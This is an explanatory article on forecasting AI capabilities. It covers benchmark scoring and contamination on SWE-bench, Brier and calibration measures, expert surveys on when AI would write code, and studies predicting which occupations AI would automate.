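# How well AI capabilities can be forecast, and the record of predictions about AI coding ability

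## What a capability forecast is and how it is scored

AI capability forecasting is the practice of stating in advance what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Most of the systems being forecast today are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and code and can then answer questions, write prose and write software. Governments, investors and AI companies act on guesses about what these systems will do in a few years, and a small field of researchers has tried to turn those guesses into statements that can later be checked. Programming is a favourite subject, in part because a computer can mark the work by running tests on the code.

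### What people forecast

The narrowest forecasts predict a score on a standard test at a set date. In its 2025 survey, AI Digest asked 421 people what the best AI would score by the end of that year on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Other forecasts predict the date of a milestone, such as the first gold-medal performance by an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some predict a rate of growth. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models on a single capability index, found that the best ones were gaining about 0.55 units a year, and projected that rate three years forward. Still other forecasts predict effects on real work, such as hours saved, revenue earned or jobs changed.

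People who seem to disagree about AI are often forecasting different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguish between when an ability first appears, when products and workplaces use it, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right.

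AI's real-world effects also look harder to forecast than its benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the AI Digest survey with actual outcomes and found that the median forecast was fairly close on four of five benchmarks. But the forecasters put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI's explanation that forecasters had fewer past figures to extrapolate from for these questions is plausible, but one survey of one year cannot establish a rule.

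### Five ways of making a forecast

An expert survey asks AI researchers for dates or probabilities and reports the median answer. The respondents know the technology firsthand, but they have no track record on the largest questions, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

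In a forecasting contest, many people put probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Some contests recruit superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Prediction markets do something similar with bets. Pooling forecasts helps a good deal. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, the median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The drawback is that every question needs a clear answer within a reasonable time, which favours narrow questions.

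Trend extrapolation extends a curve fitted to past measurements. It assumes that progress will continue as before and needs no theory of why progress happens, but the forecaster still has to choose the shape of the curve. The evaluation group METR measures AI's time horizon, or how long a task it can complete, and the early data were compatible with both an exponential and an S-shaped curve. METR's exponential curve kept rising, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and projected a plateau in the near future.

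A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the computation, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) used to train it. In the usual form, each doubling of an input reduces the model's prediction error by a constant fraction, so a company can train several small models and calculate the error of a large one before paying to train it. Forecasting a test score also requires converting prediction error into a score, which *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) does by fitting an S-shaped curve from prediction error to results on a knowledge test.

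The most ambitious method is to model AI development itself. The modeller calculates a date from assumptions about computing budgets, efficiency and how much AI helps AI research. Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" model of 2020, which was based on estimates of the brain's computing power, gave a median of about 2050 for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to its biological estimates can move that date by decades. A scenario makes the assumptions concrete by describing one path in detail. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares actual progress with the scenario, quantity by quantity, and found that growth in computing was mostly on pace while the speed-up of AI research was behind.

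### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. SWE-bench, which appears in many forecasts about coding, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives a real bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and must change the code to fix it. To solve the task, it must pass all of a set of hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. Its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

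A score depends on both the model and the setup used to run it. Models usually attempt SWE-bench as agents, meaning that software runs them in a loop with tools so they can take many steps towards a goal. Work on the tools, prompts and computing budget to get a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it can raise the score by several points. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that three models averaged 76.1% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. When another model chose among the three attempts, the score was 78.2%; a perfect chooser would have reached 84.4%. If a forecast of "the best score" doesn't specify the setup, the result can vary by this much without anyone training a better model.

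Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Ho and colleagues use the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope that depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Set α to 1 and let capability rise in equal steps, from 4 units below the difficulty to 4 above. The score goes 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98%. Progress in the model was steady throughout; the score crawled, leapt and crawled again, because most of the tasks lie in the middle range of difficulty. A straight line through the first two scores badly underestimates the third, and one through the second and third passes 100% before the fifth.

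A benchmark's difficulty is especially hard to estimate early on, while every model scores near zero. Ho and colleagues think their own method overestimates it for the newest benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits two kinds of S-curve and a straight line to each benchmark's record scores, then uses a statistical criterion to select the best. This is sensible, but no criterion can locate a bend that the scores have not yet reached.

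Real curves also don't run from 0 to 100%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025. Guessing would score 25%, and because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, the practical maximum is near 93%.

### Saturation and contamination

MMLU had by then become saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too close to its ceiling for it to distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common saturation is. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical noise expected in that gap, call the result R, and compute e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. On this index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were highly saturated. Benchmarks with private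 test questions were not visibly less saturated, but only four of the 60 were private.

The figure of 29 depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise as if a test of n tasks had only √n, so that the largest benchmarks would not dominate. For a 500-task benchmark with a top score of 97% and a fifth-best score of 95%, the index is 0.89 by their method and 0.07 if all 500 tasks count. When they compared the two methods, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category. Under either method, once a benchmark saturates, its trend line flattens whether or not models keep improving, and forecasting next year's score becomes largely a matter of predicting the effect of faulty tasks.

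Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, inflates the score. SWE-bench Verified has suffered from both defective tasks and contamination. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, and judged that defects made 59.4% of them extremely difficult or impossible. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything else would score about 84%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score had reached 97% by September. Contamination may explain part of that score, because OpenAI also found that every leading model it tried could reproduce the original repair, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. Models may also sometimes guess what a badly written test requires.

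Leakage is widespread, but its effect on scores is less clear. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks for every model it tested. Yet when *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it had identified as contaminated, the scores of the ten best submissions fell by at most 11.8%, presumably because the models could have solved most of the leaked tasks anyway. Scores fell by more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours, and overall scores on a harder benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, fell by up to 55.9%. Leaked answers help most where the model is weakest, which is also where forecasters look for signs of progress. A forecaster can therefore predict the score correctly and still be wrong about the ability, because, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues, the rate of progress on the benchmark then diverges from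 progress in the skill.

### Scoring the forecaster

The simplest measure is point error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The median forecast for Cybench was 62% and the best score was 82%, an error of 20 points. The score had started at 35%, so the forecasters predicted 27 points of a 47-point rise. A ratio is more natural for revenue, where they were off by a factor of 1.9. Point error can mislead near the top of a benchmark, because a forecast of 90% when the outcome is 95% misses by only five points but predicts twice as many failures as occurred.

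Careful forecasters also give a range. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, so over many such intervals, about 80% should contain it. A forecaster was overconfident if only half do, and made the ranges too wide if nearly all do. A small sample is weak evidence of either problem. With ten independent intervals that each have a true 80% chance of containing the outcome, six or fewer will contain it about one time in eight. Forecasts about AI are also rarely independent, since one surprising model can put several outcomes outside their intervals at once.

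Coverage is a special case of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If someone gives many events a 70% chance each, about 70% of them should happen. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) measures calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and comparing the average probability in each bin with the share of events that happened. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If three in ten questions resolve "yes", for example, answering 30% to every question gives perfect calibration.

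The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish events that happen from events that do not. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.084 for the community forecasts of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on 568 questions. The same community scored 0.100 on a subset of 414, so averages from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

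Suppose a forecaster gives one event a 2% chance and another 8%, and both happen. The Brier scores are (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 and (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85. Something similar happened in the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and domain experts gave 8.6%. The experts' probability was nearly four times as high, but their score was only slightly better, because squaring gives all confident misses almost the same score. The logarithmic score, a common alternative equal to −ln p for an event that happens, separates the 2% and 8% forecasts more sharply, at 3.9 and 2.5. A single miss of this kind is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If a forecaster gives 2% to fifty events and exactly one happens, the average Brier score is 0.02, which is excellent.

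### Hit rates and other traps

Many public predictions come without probabilities, so they can only be scored by hit rate. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the year after. It has graded 69 so far, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Few forecasters publish such a complete record, but it is still hard to say whether the record is good. If partial hits count as misses and the forecasters thought each prediction 50% likely, their Brier score is 0.25 and their calibration is nearly perfect. If they thought each one 90% likely, the same outcomes give a score of 0.43, which is worse than they would get by assigning 50% to every prediction.

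The authors fairly object to comparing their predictions with a coin flip, since most of them name unusual events, and anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. But they don't estimate how often such events occur, so their 48% has no baseline. If the usual rate were one in ten, 48% would be remarkable. In the 2022 tournament, which did have baselines, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

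Grading also leaves room for judgement. The State of AI Report's 2025 predictions had two hits, five partials and three misses, so its success rate for the year is 20% if partials count as misses, 45% if they count as half, and 70% if they count as hits. Vague wording leaves even more room for judgement. One of the report's open forecasts for 2027 is ["AGI 2027"]([S24]), with no test attached.

The State of AI Report will have to decide afterwards what would have counted as a correct prediction. Even a fairly concrete prediction can be hard to grade. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's mid-year check of earlier predictions, reviews a prediction that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading mathematics or computer science venue. By then, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough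 to write the paper. The forecaster called the prediction ambiguous but said AI had exceeded it in spirit.

Forecasters as a group look more accurate than they are because people remember the bold predictions that came true. The State of AI Report's summary of its own record opens with its strongest predictions, though it also lists the misses. Selection also happens before any outcome is known. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

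Some forecasters have a stake in the answer. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms with the largest investments in AI often make the most aggressive claims about when it will arrive, so neither is independent evidence for the other. A company may also control the outcome being forecast. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' persuasiveness, but OpenAI dropped the category that April and the question was never resolved.

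People who study past forecasts also make mistakes. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a collection of past predictions and concluded that experts' forecasts of AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

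## Expert surveys on when machines would write code

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 95 predicted dates for the arrival of AI. The experts in it contradicted each other considerably, and that finding stands. A spreadsheet error spoiled their comparison of experts with non-experts. Grace worked out that the column they had taken for a list of experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a date, so some people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

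Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession. Among people working on artificial general intelligence, 54% of the predicted dates were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's dates were more than 75 years ahead. Predictions therefore differed by profession, but this doesn't show which group's were better. The database also includes only people who chose to name a date. A survey avoids this problem by selecting people before asking for their predictions. The first of Katja Grace's own surveys was already under way when she published her correction in May 2016.

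### Who answered

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and got 738 responses, about 17% of those contacted. In October 2023 it expanded the survey to six publication venues and offered participants $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that this survey received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%.

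Low response rates can bias a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In 2023, researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The shortage of industry researchers matters because industry builds the largest models. But most of the traits that Grace and colleagues checked made little difference to people's forecasts. Region was the exception. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than everyone else.

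### How the answers became one date

Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a two-parameter curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right. They then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone is feasible within t years. The headline date is the year F(t) reaches 50%.

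The median of the averaged curve may be a date that no respondent believes in. Suppose one respondent is certain that a milestone will fall between 5 and 15 years from now, and another is certain it will fall between 50 and 100. The averaged curve climbs to 50% by year 15 and stays flat until year 50, so its median could be any year in between, when neither respondent expects the milestone. With hundreds of respondents the curve is smoother, but it still mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and averaging them require judgement.

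### The programming milestones

The surveys asked when particular tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do them within a year if it chose to. The oldest programming task is to write concise, efficient, readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a method of sorting lists. The system receives only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort sorting lists. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added harder tasks. One was to build a website, including secure payment processing, from a set of specifications with no further human input. Another was to follow a one-sentence instruction to download an open-source language model and fine-tune it (train it further) until it improved on a chosen benchmark.

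| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable Python for simple algorithms | 2024 or 2026 | 2025 | about 2025 | 2021 |
| Payment-processing website | not asked | not asked | by 2028 | no dated test |
| Fine-tuning a language model | not asked | not asked | by 2028 | no dated test |

The Python task has two dates for 2016 because the averaged curve reached 50% after 8.2 years, while the median answer among respondents who gave a year was ten years. The date of 2021 comes from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded both the 2016 and the 2022 forecasts. OpenAI released Codex, a model trained on public code, that year. A strict grader could object that Codex's training data contained many copies of quicksort, so the model had more information than a definition and some examples. If the restriction applies only to what the user supplies,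 which is the more natural reading, the 2016 panel's forecasts were three to five years too late.

The later panels did worse. In 2022, a year after AI could do the Python task, the median respondent still put it three years in the future. In October 2023, seven months after the release of GPT-4, the even-odds date was still about two years away. Some respondents may have assumed they wouldn't be asked about something AI could already do, and so took the question to mean a harder task.

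There seems to be no published test of the other two tasks against the survey's exact wording. Judging by how well the best systems now do on SWE-bench Verified, a leading lab could very probably get one to build a payment site or fine-tune a model within a year, which would mean both milestones arrived before 2028. How long before is unclear, partly because the question does not specify whether the site may use an existing payment company's service, as most human developers would.

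Respondents thought the rest of their own job was much harder to automate. They expected machines to be able to fine-tune a model in about five years, but to need 12 years to replicate a good machine-learning paper and 19 to research and write one. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. Perhaps AI researchers know the difficult parts of their own work and overlook those of other people's. Their forecasts were not very firm, though. AI Impacts reported that between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for fully automating AI researchers moved a quarter of a century closer.

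### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023) scored all 32 narrow milestones in the 2016 survey. He used the median answers of respondents who had named years to find the probability they gave each milestone of being met within five and a half years, which left labs one more year to do the work before his cut-off in February 2023. Where the five-and-a-half-year mark fell between two stated points, he used the lower probability. He judged that the experts had expected about nine milestones to be met and that ten had been. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if every forecast had been 1.5 times later and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times sooner.

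The panel was about right on the overall pace but much worse at predicting which milestones would be met. Someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance, the panel's own average, would have scored 0.22. Levermore thinks the experts had some idea of which areas would move fastest, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts at random among the milestones. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the experts knew only a little about the order. In Levermore's judgement, text generation and coding moved faster than the experts expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

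Alexander compared dates instead and was impressed at first. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The panel had forecast a good high-school history essay by AI for 2023, which Alexander considered exactly right, although Levermore did not count that milestone as met.

The ten-year mark passed in mid-2026. According to the median answers in Levermore's table, nine milestones had reached a 90% chance by then, nineteen had reached 50%, and four were at 10% or below, so the panel expected about 18 successes. A 50% forecast adds the same amount to a Brier score whether or not the milestone happened, so the score depends only on the outcomes of the other thirteen.

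Two of the four long shots were in mathematics. The median respondent expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, around 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of top journals around 2066. AI won Olympiad gold in 2025 and has since settled open research problems, so it is fair to count both as met. The other two long shots, writing a bestselling novel and decoding a newly discovered language, are presumably still unmet. Four of the nine near-certainties had been met by 2023. The other five were telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, and folding laundry.

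The 2026 score then lies between 0.20, if all five are now feasible, and 0.33, if none is. At least four must be feasible for the panel to beat 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. Levermore and Alexander both marked all five as unmet in 2023, but the survey's definition makes them hard to grade, because a lab that could master Angry Birds within a year may never have tried.

### How the wording moves the date

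The surveys' most quoted result is the forecast date for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it.

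| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance, all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines should become able to do every occupation at about the same time as they become able to do every task. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the gap can't be explained by one group being more optimistic.

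The surrounding questions may explain some of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that "every task" does not. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents took automation to mean adoption, despite the instructions, but they don't know which explanation is right.

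A smaller difference in how the question was asked also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and half gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. A consistent forecaster would give the same forecast either way. In 2023, the group that named years forecast a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks within 17 years, while the group that gave probabilities forecast the same chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 weights the two groups equally because nobody knows which method is more accurate.

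The effect is less regular on narrow tasks. Levermore checked ten and found that when respondents stated a probability, their forecasts were later for five tasks, the same for three and earlier for two. The effect seems strongest where respondents have the least information. Alexander attributes it to most respondents having no settled view and making up an answer on the spot, which would leave them open to any hint about what sounds reasonable.

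### The jump between 2022 and 2023

The year by which respondents gave machines even odds of doing all tasks moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. A different mix of respondents probably doesn't explain the change, because people from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also found the shift statistically significant among respondents who named years, in the later journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

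It was reasonable for respondents to revise their forecasts after surprising news, but their forecasts for specific tasks seem to have changed oddly little. On the 32 narrow tasks in both surveys, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of success moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. If respondents had reasoned from particular abilities to general ones, a 13-year shift in the general forecast should have come with larger shifts in the task forecasts. More likely, many of them sensed that AI was moving faster and adjusted the general forecast to match.

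The field's forecast for human-level AI, which in early 2023 could be cited as 2060, moved more than a decade earlier within the year. Forecasts differed by even more, 17 years, depending on whether respondents were asked to name a year or state a probability. The shift toward earlier dates is more trustworthy than either date, because the wording stayed the same and even the 2023 group with the later forecasts expected human-level AI sooner than the combined 2022 panel had.

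The 2022 survey also casts doubt on the 2016 survey's success. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than the 2022 panel's median dates and none later. Eight of the nine fell outside the range the panel had thought likely. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five of these milestones, which the panel had expected in four to ten years. AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 panel's median date for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027.

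Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable: a few for an easy task, five to ten for a middling one, and fifty for a hard one. Someone who always says "six years" would be right in 2016 about something that happens in 2022, but wrong if asked again in the summer of 2022. The survey medians partly fit this explanation. In the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for a typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if people had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

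### What surveys are still good for

Grace and colleagues gave two reasons in 2017 for expecting AI researchers to have some foresight. First, although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and people close to the work may notice the trend. Second, averaging removes some of the error in individual guesses. They acknowledged that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation in a long-running study. Over the first six years, the researchers surveyed were about right on how many milestones would be reached, but not on which ones.

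Averaging forecasts provably helps under the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose two pundits give an event chances of 10% and 70%, and it happens. They score 0.81 and 0.09, an average of 0.45, while their mean forecast of 40% scores 0.36. Because the Brier score squares each forecast's error, the mean forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. A reader who picks a pundit at random should therefore expect to score no better than the panel's mean forecast, and usually worse.

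Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, as in 2022, when every resolved milestone came earlier than forecast. A reader might also do better than the panel by following a pundit with a proven record. AI researchers had no such records in 2016, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panels, which include superforecasters, are one attempt to establish them.

Surveys also preserve the predictions that turned out badly. The Angry Birds forecast is still on record with its probabilities and the exact wording of the question, a fuller record than most pundits leave of their predictions.

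## Predictions of which tasks would be automated first

The 2016 survey panel predicted AI's overall pace better than the order in which tasks would be automated. Other people have tried to infer the order from the nature of the tasks, and several of them were wrong about programming.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that tasks people find hard tend to be easier for machines than tasks people find easy, contrary to what most people assume. Computers could already play decent checkers, but nobody could give a robot the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, and people find it hard because they are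 not very good at it.

Moravec's paradox implies that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how soon it will be automated, but it does not provide a better way to forecast. Chess and programming are both hard for people, yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and no model could write simple programs on request until 24 years later.

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane sorted tasks by what a computer would need to do them. Some tasks, such as arithmetic, follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down. Others depend on recognising patterns, and the people who do them can't state the rules they follow. Levy and Murnane gave driving as an example of a task that would stay with people. They thought that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to weigh too many things at once for anyone to work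 out the rules. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) contrasts that passage with Google's announcement six years later that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

Levy and Murnane correctly predicted that nobody would write out the rules for a left turn, but they wrongly concluded that this would prevent automated driving. Engineers could instead train software on large amounts of driving data. Even so, sixteen years after Google's announcement, most taxis still have a driver. Programming also looks safe from automation by Levy and Murnane's test, since there is no rulebook for turning a vague request into working code.

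### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

The economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne thought that, with enough data, computers could take over almost any task that didn't require creativity, social intelligence, or handling irregular objects in cluttered places. They estimated the probability that computers could do the entire job for each of 702 American occupations.

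They first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford, to label the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They went through each occupation's task list in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs, and gave the occupation a 1 if they thought existing equipment could do every task, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They then described all 702 occupations by nine O\*NET ratings that matched the bottlenecks: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

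A classifier, which is a program that learns from examples to sort things into classes, related the nine ratings to the labels. It assigns each occupation a number f, with similar occupations getting similar numbers, and converts it to a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The classifier sets f to zero by default, which gives a probability of 50%, and departs from that value only where it has labelled examples of similar occupations.

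| Occupation | Researchers' label | Probability of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Event planners | 0 | 3.7% |
| Software developers, applications | none | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | none | 4.7% |
| Software developers, systems software | none | 13% |
| Computer programmers | none | 48% |
| Taxi drivers | 1 | 89% |
| Waiters | 0 | 94% |
| Telemarketers | none | 99% |

The researchers did not label developers or programmers, so those probabilities come entirely from the nine ratings. In the American classification, developers design software and programmers write code to the developers' specifications. Developers presumably rated higher on originality and negotiation. The 48% for programmers is close to the classifier's default, so it may reflect a lack of similar examples as much as evidence that their jobs were at risk.

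Frey and Osborne tested the method by training the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the classifier ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels were therefore consistent with the ratings, but the test can't show whether they were right, because it checks predictions based on some of the researchers' opinions against their other opinions. For some occupations, such as waiters, the classifier's result also replaced the researchers' label.

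Their text forecast AI coding better than their table did. They wrote that even software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable, and that big databases of code could eventually let algorithms learn to write programs to a person's specification. They also observed that computers do best when the criteria for success are measurable and easy to evaluate. They treated a developer's originality as a barrier to automation in their model, but none of its nine ratings records how much data a job produces or how easily a computer can check the work, the two features that would help most to overcome that barrier.

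The study's most famous number, that 47% of American employment was at high risk, is the share of workers in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%. Frey and Osborne gave no firm date, suggesting "perhaps a decade or two", and declined to predict how many jobs would actually be lost, so the probabilities can't yet be given a Brier score. The 4.2% for application developers refers to AI fully taking over the job, which hasn't happened. But Frey and Osborne did suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, and anyone who did so would have expected AI to affect taxi drivers and restaurant workers well before software developers or mathematicians.

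### Exposure to language models

Ten years later, in *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked a narrower question about individual tasks. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately sorted the 19,265 tasks listed in O\*NET into three groups: tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up this much (E1), tasks that would also need software built around the model (E2), and tasks with no such saving.

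An occupation then gets three scores. The lowest, α, is the share of its tasks in E1. The one most people quote, β, adds half the share in E2, and the highest, ζ, adds all of it. If three of a job's ten equally important tasks are E1 and four are E2, α is 30%, β is 50% and ζ is 70%. On the β measure, 19% of American workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed.

Holding other skills equal, the human raters' α was 64 percentage points higher in occupations where programming matters most than in those where it matters least, the largest effect of any skill. In a March 2026 analysis, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a β of 94% for computer and mathematical occupations as a group. The five occupations with the highest β from human raters were survey researchers, writers, translators, public relations specialists and animal scientists. Frey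 and Osborne had given all five less than a 40% chance of automation, and writers 3.8%.

The later study's task was easier because programmers were already using AI to complete their code by 2023, so a high rating for programming described existing tools. Eloundou and colleagues also did not predict when companies would adopt the models, or whether the models would help workers or replace them.

Time saved and jobs lost are only loosely connected. Suppose AI halves the time every programming task takes. A company that wants the same amount of software needs half as many programmers. If software becomes cheaper and customers order twice as much, the company needs as many programmers as before. If they order three times as much, it has to hire more.

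The exposure scores predicted well where people would use AI, but they have been a worse guide to employment. Anthropic found that 97% of its models' observed use was on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed, although only about half of all tasks had that rating. Anthropic also built its own measure, which counts a task only if people use Claude for it at work, and gives it full weight only if the AI does the task outright. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, while computer and mathematical occupations as a whole scored only 33%. For every ten-point increase in this measure, the US government's projected job growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. The older exposure score alone had no such relationship with projected growth. This is a weak test, because the government's projections are themselves forecasts and, as Anthropic notes, have added little to a straight-line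 extrapolation in the past.

Employment data showed no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. But Anthropic found that 22- to 25-year-olds were starting jobs in exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant.

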